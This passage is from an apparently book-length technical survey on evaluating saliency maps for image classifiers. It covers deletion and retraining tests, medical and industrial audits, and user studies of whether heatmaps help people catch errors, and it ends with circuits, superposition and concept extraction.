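Removal tests alter the image and leave the trained model unchanged. To compute a deletion curve, the software removes the pixels the map ranks highest, runs the model, and repeats with the next group until no pixels are left. If the map is faithful, the model's score falls early, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map produces a large area.

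Suppose an engineer divides a picture of the can into five equal parts. Map A ranks them in the order rim, tab, printing, shadow, belt, and map B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Parts removed or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
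| Insertion, map A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The area is the average height of the curve, with the points joined by straight lines. Map A is better on both tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a can looks like.

But as with edits made by hand, the result may look like nothing in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures of that kind. This means a deletion curve can fall steeply even when the map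 is worthless.

### Retraining, and what it measures instead

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps rank the most informative pixels highest, these networks should be less accurate than networks trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

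They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all twelve uninformative features.

On three large photograph collections, simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

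ROAR can give a faithful map a low score. Suppose the old detector uses only the can's rim, although the tab would have served equally well. A faithful map highlights the rim. After the rim is removed, the retrained detector learns to use the tab, its accuracy doesn't fall, and the map scores low despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and test several levels of removal to detect it, but a low score may still mean only that the image contained other evidence.

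The opposite error is possible too, because a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Carter and colleagues' selected fragments had the same problem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels:

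I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the label, M is the mask of removed pixels, x′ is the altered picture, and I is the information, in bits, that one gives about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the information the mask adds when the altered picture is already known.

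Suppose the task is to tell whether a can lies on the left or the right of the belt, each equally likely, and the map correctly marks the whole can. The remaining pixels show only bare belt, so they give 0 bits. The mask gives 1 bit, because it is on the same side as the can. If grey pixels make the mask visible in the altered picture, the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained network can then answer perfectly by finding the grey patch, so the map appears to have failed even though it is correct. If the altered picture doesn't reveal where the mask was, the third term is 1 and the total is 0, which is the right result for a correct map.

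Rong and colleagues therefore fill the removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus some noise, to make the mask hard to find. They report that retraining makes no significant difference to the results when the pixels are filled this way. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%.

Both tests can favor smooth maps. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing the top 70% of pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not reduce a retrained network's accuracy, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smoothness. Blurring another method's maps improved its result to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent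 bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD. A coarse red patch over the can may score better than a precise outline simply because a solid hole is harder to fill in than scattered dots.

### When the map changes but the label does not

Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that people can manipulate saliency maps. In Ghorbani's line of work, altering an image too slightly for a person to notice changes the map but not the label. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) treat similar findings by other groups as a reason to doubt the maps' reliability.

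Kindermans and colleagues proposed a check called input invariance, which says that a change that doesn't affect the model's decision shouldn't alter the explanation. Suppose one detector scores a pixel by its brightness minus 100. Another receives every brightness raised by 50 and subtracts 150, so the scores are identical. The slope of the score is 1 in both detectors. But for a pixel with an original brightness of 120, a method that multiplies the slope by the input value gives 120 in the first detector and 170 in the second, only because of the added 50.

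That kind of change is a fault of the method. When a map shifts after a tiny change to the image, the method may not be at fault, because the model's own slopes can change abruptly. In the earlier example, the score rises with the rim's brightness up to 1 and then stays flat. The slope is 1 at a brightness of 0.99 and 0 at 1.01, so the rim disappears from the gradient map even though the score rises by only 0.01. Both maps are correct, because darkening the rim very slightly would lower the score in the first image but not in the second.

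Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, make this argument precise for a model with one layer, whose score is a smooth function H of a weighted sum of the pixels. For the simple gradient,

change in map ≤ (largest value of |H″|) × (size of the weights)² × (change in image)

where H″ is the rate at which the slope of H changes. The map can jump only if the model's slopes change quickly or its weights are large. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and a network that replaces negatives with zero has sudden jumps in slope that no such bound can limit. Still, it puts the cause in the model.

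If so, training should be able to reduce the instability. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on deliberately altered images and found that the maps changed less when they added noise, but accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, an easy subset of ImageNet. The maps became less stable by another measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. On pictures of clothing, this score, where lower is better, rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for simple gradients. Smoothing the network's intermediate grids during training brought it down to 11.77.

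An operator comparing the saliency maps of two neighbouring frames can't tell from the maps alone whether a shift between them reflects a real change in the detector's slopes. To find out for the rim, the operator can raise and lower its brightness slightly in each frame and record the score.

### How the filling changes the ranking

Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, but a saliency map can still be faithful to a weak model. They ranked the patches of each scan by importance, removed them in steps of 5%, and repeated this deletion test with different fillings for the removed patches.

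With black filling, the methods that target a particular class had areas between 0.346 and 0.358. A random order had 0.355, so the test could hardly distinguish any of these methods from chance. An area of 0.35 means that the model's confidence averaged close to one third over the whole test, which is what a three-class model would give by guessing. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans, so the first few black patches were probably enough to disrupt the model's predictions, whatever they covered.

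Transformers allow patches to be removed more cleanly, because blocking a patch from the attention calculation makes the model work as though the patch did not exist. With this method, the random order had an area of 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines slopes with the transformer's attention weights, each had 0.336. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion, and Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead when the researchers counted only the first 30% of the patches.

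Some of the methods use only attention weights, so they give the same map for "malignant" and "benign". To compare them fairly with the others, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose to 0.475, not far from random, because much of its advantage had come from being class-specific.

The filling mattered even more in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which compared four networks on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. The researchers used Attention Rollout for a vision transformer (ViT-Tiny). This method multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that, like a convolutional network, keeps a grid of locations. The table gives deletion areas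 for one trained copy of each network on 198 wafers.

| Network and its map | Its map, black filling | Its map, blurred filling | RISE map, black filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, but its native map is by far the best with black filling and nearly the worst with blurred filling. Black is a sensible choice for wafers because zero already means "no wafer" in the data. The researchers suggest that blurring leaves traces of a small defect, which lowers the score of a map that marks the defect precisely.

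On the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM was about as good as a random order, which scored 0.50 and 0.51. The ResNet18 maps show why, since the red patch was in the upper left corner of almost every wafer, whatever the defect. Such a map is very stable even when it is wrong. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 scored higher for stability than Attention Rollout did (0.89 against 0.85).

RISE found influential pixels in all four networks, so the poor results came from the maps. RISE had an advantage in this test because it builds its map by hiding parts of the image, which is also how the deletion test works. But on photographs of manufactured objects, Grad-CAM beat RISE for all three networks that keep a grid. For ResNet18, the deletion area was 0.41 with Grad-CAM and 0.89 with RISE. Attention Rollout did badly on the photographs, with an area of 0.77, although its maps overlapped the real defects more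 than any other native map did.

The two audits also have different results for vision transformers. Grad-CAM was among the best methods for breast MRI, but for ViT-Tiny on wafer maps its area was 0.49, no better than random. The networks differ in size, training and data, so we cannot predict from the type of network alone which map will be faithful.

### Separating a bad map from a bad classifier

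Saliency maps often miss the object, and the cause may be the image, the classifier or the map. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate these causes using 1,345 mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had outlined. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of others. Integrated Gradients and an occlusion method, which blurs one region at a time, showed similar gaps between dense and other breasts.

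Much of the difference came from the kinds of cancer. Clusters of calcium specks made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and all the methods did worse on these clusters than on solid lumps. Jaheen also measured how much saliency per pixel the lesion received compared with the rest of the breast. For Grad-CAM, this ratio was 45% lower in dense breasts before adjusting for differences such as lesion type. After adjustment it was about 10% lower, which was not statistically significant. For occlusion it was still 32% lower, mostly because of one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, none of the gaps was significant.

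The audit's controls are its most useful part. To test whether the images themselves explained the gap between dense and other breasts, Jaheen made a map without a classifier, marking small spots brighter than their surroundings. This map also did worse in dense breasts, so the cancers there do stand out less, but its gap was smaller than those of the saliency methods. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference from occlusion was significant. To test whether the gap depended on what the classifiers had learned, Jaheen replaced their weights with random ones. The gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and also for Integrated Gradients on the one network where it was tested.

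Jaheen tested how much the classifiers relied on each cancer by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in score with the drop after filling in same-shaped regions elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. A saliency map that misses a cancer in a dense breast may therefore accurately reflect a classifier that also misses it. In a ROAD test, removing the most salient pixels lowered the score more than removing the least salient ones in 94% to 99% of views, which supports this reading.

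The engineer could use the same controls on the belt images. If heatmaps miss cans more often on wet rubber, the engineer can paint over the can to match the surrounding belt and measure how far the score falls. A smaller fall on wet rubber than on dry rubber would suggest that the problem is in the detector, which a better heatmap would not fix.

### Where the tests disagree

| Method | Random weights | Removal with retraining | Removal without retraining |
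|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Passes | No better than random on large photograph sets | Worse than Guided Backpropagation with blurred filling |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes if the signs are kept | No better than random on large photograph sets | Worse than Guided Backpropagation on photographs, but above chance on most mammograms |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails on ordinary photographs, passes on two-object pictures | No better than random on large photograph sets | Beats simple gradients with blurred filling |
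| Grad-CAM | Passes | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | Joint best on breast MRI, about random on wafers with convolutional networks |

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) trained a second network to produce the masks, and its maps passed two of the tests, weight randomisation and ROAR. RISE, another masking method, was the best method on wafers but often the worst on photographs of objects.

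Guided Backpropagation is the clearest example of why the tests give conflicting results. It tends to mark edges, which most classifiers need. Blurring the marked regions therefore lowers the classifier's score, so the method does well on a removal test even if its map would be nearly the same for another model. The map is a fair guide to where the image contains usable detail, but a poor guide to what this particular detector has learned. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues included an edge filter among their controls, and any removal test could include one.

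A score from one test on one dataset therefore helps little in choosing a method for a new detector. The inspection audit recommends testing each combination of model, map and filling on its own data. For the belt, the operator would run deletion tests on a few hundred saved frames, using two or more fillings, and compare the heatmap with a random order, an edge filter and RISE. If the heatmap does no better than the random order, the operator has no reason to consult it when a can goes missing.

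## Testing whether saliency maps help people find errors

A saliency map can pass tests of whether it reflects the model's behavior and still not help the person looking at it. Suppose the belt detector labels a jar lid "can" with a score of 0.57, and the map shows a red patch on the lid. The operator may find the map clear and convincing, learn from it which other objects the detector will call cans, or notice that the label is wrong. A map can be clear and convincing without helping the operator predict other labels or notice the error, yet studies often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another.

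### Liking the map

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they ran two experiments with online workers. In one, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses much the same task with 200 participants. The task tests whether people can tell from a map which label it is for, which they would need to do before using the map for anything else.

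In the other experiment, which was about trust, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 scored 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model. But they used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the workers had no errors to find. Guided Backpropagation also did fairly well, although it later failed the randomisation check on ordinary photographs. The workers may simply have preferred the network with the cleaner-looking maps.

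Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a map made them trust the classification. Maps from an ordinary network averaged 2.02, and maps from a network with adversarial training and smoothing averaged 3.14. Yet the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures (89.9% against 80.3% on clothing, and 90.9% against 80.8% on CIFAR-10). The students were judging the pictures in front of them and could hardly have known this, so their ratings are an unreliable guide to which model to trust.

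Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people who had worked with one of four kinds of explanation how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as naming birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as driving. An operator with the same preference in a low-risk use would accept about six extra mistakes per hundred objects to keep the heatmaps.

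In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants first named the object in a masked picture. They then saw the whole picture with its correct label and chose the clearest heatmap. The second task can't show whether a heatmap helps people find mistakes, because the participants already knew the correct label.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a direct version of the prediction test with 1,150 online participants. Each person saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images, and did this three times. Some people also saw heatmaps while learning, but nobody saw them during the test, since a map could reveal the answer. One group learned with a control map, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier.

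The three tasks were telling huskies from wolves with a classifier that relied on the background, telling two families of leaves apart, and telling kit foxes from red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the examples, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the third round for some methods.

| Seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
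|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Simple gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

On the first task, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and an occlusion method than with no map over all three rounds. The control map did not help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier and not from having a picture to study. The gains on leaves were smaller, and the simple gradient was among the best methods there, although it was one of the weakest for huskies. For the foxes, where the aim was to understand the classifier's failures, no method was better than having no map.

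Colin and colleagues also found that the deletion test didn't predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. The deletion score only tests a heatmap against the detector, so an engineer who uses it to pick a heatmap for the belt still has to check whether that heatmap helps the operator.

### Noticing that a label is wrong

Most people who look at a heatmap want to know whether to believe the label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay users an image with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most users also saw one kind of visual aid. One aid, Extremal Perturbation, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score high. Another, the salient-object map, came from a separate network that marks the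 most noticeable object and uses no information from the classifier.

| Visual aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group managed on dogs. Only a third of the images in the pool had correct labels. Another third had wrong labels, and the last third were adversarial images that also had wrong labels.

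Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Software that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People with the confidence score alone reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. This was the study's best result for heatmaps, and a four-point gain would be useful in practice. But the salient-object map gave a similar gain, so heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object or by making people more sceptical. Users of the salient-object map did reject labels more often.

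On dog breeds, with the same weighting, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the software alone. Most of them knew too little about dogs to correct its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar training images were right 76.67% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.00% of the time, though the groups were tiny.

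Kim and colleagues used a different design, with 950 participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With Grad-CAM maps on photographs of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

Another task separates prediction from error detection. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species whose name they couldn't see. They picked the species they thought was correct and the one they thought the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on each question.

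| | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Picked the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

The saliency maps helped people identify what the classifier had chosen, but not whether the choice was correct. When the classifier was wrong, people could still identify its choice at twice the rate of guessing, but they found the correct species no more often than by chance.

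The experiment had no group without maps, because with the species names hidden, that group would have had no basis for its answers. It therefore can't show whether maps are better than no maps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on the grounds that such ratings are unreliable. This criticism is fair for some of the questions, mainly those about methods that compare image parts with stored examples, but it applies less to a choice between four maps.

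### Faults that nobody has mentioned

In the experiments so far, people judged one prediction at a time. Relying on a spurious feature is a fault in the whole model, and the person checking the model may not know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some classifiers to rely on an added signal, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on such a signal.

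The median rating for the faulty model was 4 with no explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. Only the group given both the warning and a concept-based method rejected the model, with a median of 2. That method measures how strongly a label depends on a feature the user names, such as stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, since the unwarned group's rating fell from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change in the right direction. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a supplier who got that answer would probably install the detector.

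Part of the difficulty is that if a detector relies on a sticker that some training cans carried, no map can highlight the sticker in frames that lack it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests more hopefully that some explanations may be effective even for unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation methods. The two positions may be compatible, because a score can detect differences between models' explanations that a person who sees only one model's maps would miss.

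### Experts and wrong advice

Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which clinicians worked through written cases of hospital patients. Showing them explanations did not make up for the harm done by a systematically biased model. This is discouraging, because doctors know far more about their images than an online worker knows about dog breeds, and so might be better at catching a model's mistakes.

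Wrong advice can greatly reduce people's accuracy even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

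Marking a location on an image may add to the problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without marks from an AI system, which had marked harmless structures on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. The study used location marks rather than saliency maps, but a saliency map's red patch on a jar lid could easily have the same effect on a new operator.

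*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But the reading with the heatmap always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same image again. The comparison also doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the model's mistakes, because it measures how well they diagnosed cancer with the model's help. A fair test would give half the readers the heatmap first and include plenty of cases that the model got wrong.

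### Maps as an automatic warning

People usually hope that a saliency map will let a reader see when the model has used the wrong part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* states this hope for X-rays of the arm. If wrong answers did come with misplaced maps, software could look for those maps too. *TrustNet*, which describes a system for detecting strokes, reports that the system's heatmaps for false alarms highlighted unimportant regions, but this finding is based on only six images.

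In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help find errors, using 25,554 chest radiographs. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on images from the same center, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one radiograph showed one finding, such as fluid around the lung. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a warning about errors would have been valuable.

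The maps often highlighted the wrong place. On 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

To turn a map into a warning signal, the researchers calculated its enrichment:

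E = (share of the map's total that lies in the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 96% of the map's total, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an E of 1. If misplaced maps revealed errors, wrong flags would have a lower E than correct ones.

The researchers compared this signal with the margin. The first two rows of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no information. The last row shows how adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector affected this figure. That detector combined the margin with a check of whether the model scored the image and its mirror image similarly.

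| Convolutional network, flagged findings | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The results for the transformer were no better. Across both models and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011. The researchers also computed LIME and SHAP maps for a subset of the images, with similar results.

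Enrichment carried some information about errors in Hanoi, but adding it to the error detector made the detector worse there. The detector had learned from the NIH data that, after accounting for confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors, but in Hanoi they went with fewer. A belt supplier who calibrated a heatmap alarm in one factory could run into the same reversal in the next.

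The margin is a modest signal, but it was more useful than enrichment. When the researchers kept the half of the Hanoi flags with the largest margins, the share of false alarms fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%.

Enrichment was more informative about findings the model had missed. After the researchers refitted the error detector with labelled cases from Stanford, adding enrichment improved it by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. They think such cases would be better used to reset the thresholds. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of lungs with edema at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford images well.

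The study has no human readers, so it tests maps only as an automatic warning. Enrichment also scores a map over the healthy lung as highly as one over the diseased lung, though a radiologist would see the difference at once. The result rules out one simple automatic warning, but only the experiments with people can show whether maps help readers find errors.

### Where is not what

The saliency maps usually highlighted the chest for both wrong and correct flags, because a shadow that a network misclassifies as a tumour is also in the chest.

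A saliency map doesn't show which property of a location mattered or what the network treated it as evidence of. A heatmap over the can fits the labels "bottle" and "cup" as well as it fits "can", since a network that gave any of these answers would have used the object's pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed early on that their maps made seemingly unreasonable mistakes look reasonable. They counted this as an advantage, but for someone trying to catch mistakes it is closer to a warning.

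Colin and colleagues suggest that this is why the maps failed on foxes. Learning that the classifier uses the ears is little help if the user doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. With huskies and wolves, knowing where was almost enough, because the fault was that the classifier relied on the snow. To test the idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. They had only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so the correlation is suggestive at best, though it fits the other evidence. Elisha and colleagues also warn that users may misread a map that shows something other than what they want to know.

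Similar training images can give people some idea of what the classifier saw in the area a heatmap highlights. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The heatmap highlighted the bird, which didn't help. The three training pictures showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph didn't have. At the belt, showing an operator three stored pictures of cans next to the picture of the jar lid might alert them sooner than a red patch would. The dog results show that such pictures only help people who can see the difference.

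### Where maps have earned their place

Saliency maps have a better record when an expert checks many images for a fault tied to a particular part of the image. The source tag in the horse photographs is the best-known case. Selvaraju and colleagues describe another, in which they trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

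Adebayo and colleagues' measurements support this use, within limits. Some of their models relied on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands. When the X-ray contained the tag, the maps generally highlighted it. The maps were much less reliable for a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag does not prove a fault.

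An engineer who suspects that wet rubber is influencing the classifier should therefore choose frames that contain it, compute the maps for the label "can", and look at about a hundred maps instead of one. If the maps repeatedly highlight the rubber, the next step is the belt-swap test.

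## Reading internal features and asking models for reasons

A saliency map shows at best where a network found its evidence, not what the evidence was. To learn more, some researchers study the numbers inside a trained network, some build networks that must derive a label from named features, and some ask a vision-language model to explain its answer in words.

### What a single unit responds to

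A unit is one filter in a layer, or one of the numbers that a transformer computes for each patch. To find out what a unit responds to, an engineer can run thousands of photographs through the network and look at those that produce the highest outputs. Feature visualisation instead creates an image. The software starts with random pixels and uses the gradient of the unit's output to adjust them in small steps until the output stops rising.

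In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to InceptionV1, an image classifier, then tested their conclusions in other ways. Some of its units seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The researchers drew artificial curves at many angles, and each unit responded only near its own angle. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's output fell and the output of the unit for the next angle rose. They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a curve detector from simpler ones, and used this to set the weights of a new detector by hand. The new detector behaved much like the original, which would have been unlikely if their account of the unit were wrong.

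Other units, called polysemantic, respond to several different things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthetic pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic units make the weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

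### A circuit that detects cars

A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars, and they could read from the weights how it does so:

1. Units in earlier layers respond to windows, and others respond to wheels.
2. The car unit's filter slides across the grids of those outputs.
3. Its weights favour windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom.

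Suppose a window adds 2 at the top and subtracts 1 at the bottom, while a wheel adds 2 at the bottom and subtracts 1 at the top. An upright car then gives 4. An upside-down car gives −2, which the layer replaces with zero. This calculation is close to a reason in the ordinary sense, such as "car, because there are windows above wheels". A person can recognise the parts involved and use the reason to predict that an overturned car will get a weak response.

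In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has units.

Suppose, for example, that a waste classifier stores three features in two units, whose values can be negative. A rim sets the units to (1, 0), a bottle neck to (−0.5, 0.87) and a carton fold to (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero.

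| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for "rim" | Reading for "neck" | Reading for "fold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle neck | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carton fold | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rim and bottle neck | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither unit stands for a single feature, but each feature can be recovered in full when it appears alone. When a rim and a bottle neck appear together, both readings drop by half. If a real belt detector stored features this way, a can lying against a bottle could get a lower score, and inspecting any single unit would not reveal why.

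### Separating mixed features

If features are spread over several units, the natural next step is to look for combinations of units instead of single ones. CRAFT, a concept-extraction method, does this for one label at a time. The software cuts many pictures of cans into crops and records a layer's outputs in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit. It then approximates that table as a product of two smaller ones:

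A ≈ U × W

With 5,000 crops, 512 units and ten concepts, W has ten rows of 512 numbers, and each row describes one concept as a mixture of units. U has 5,000 rows of ten numbers, which give the amount of each concept in each crop. No entry may be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. The software can then vary the amount of one concept and measure how much the score for "can" changes. A person still has to choose the number of concepts and interpret each one, for example by looking at the crops with the most of concept 3 and deciding that they show rims.

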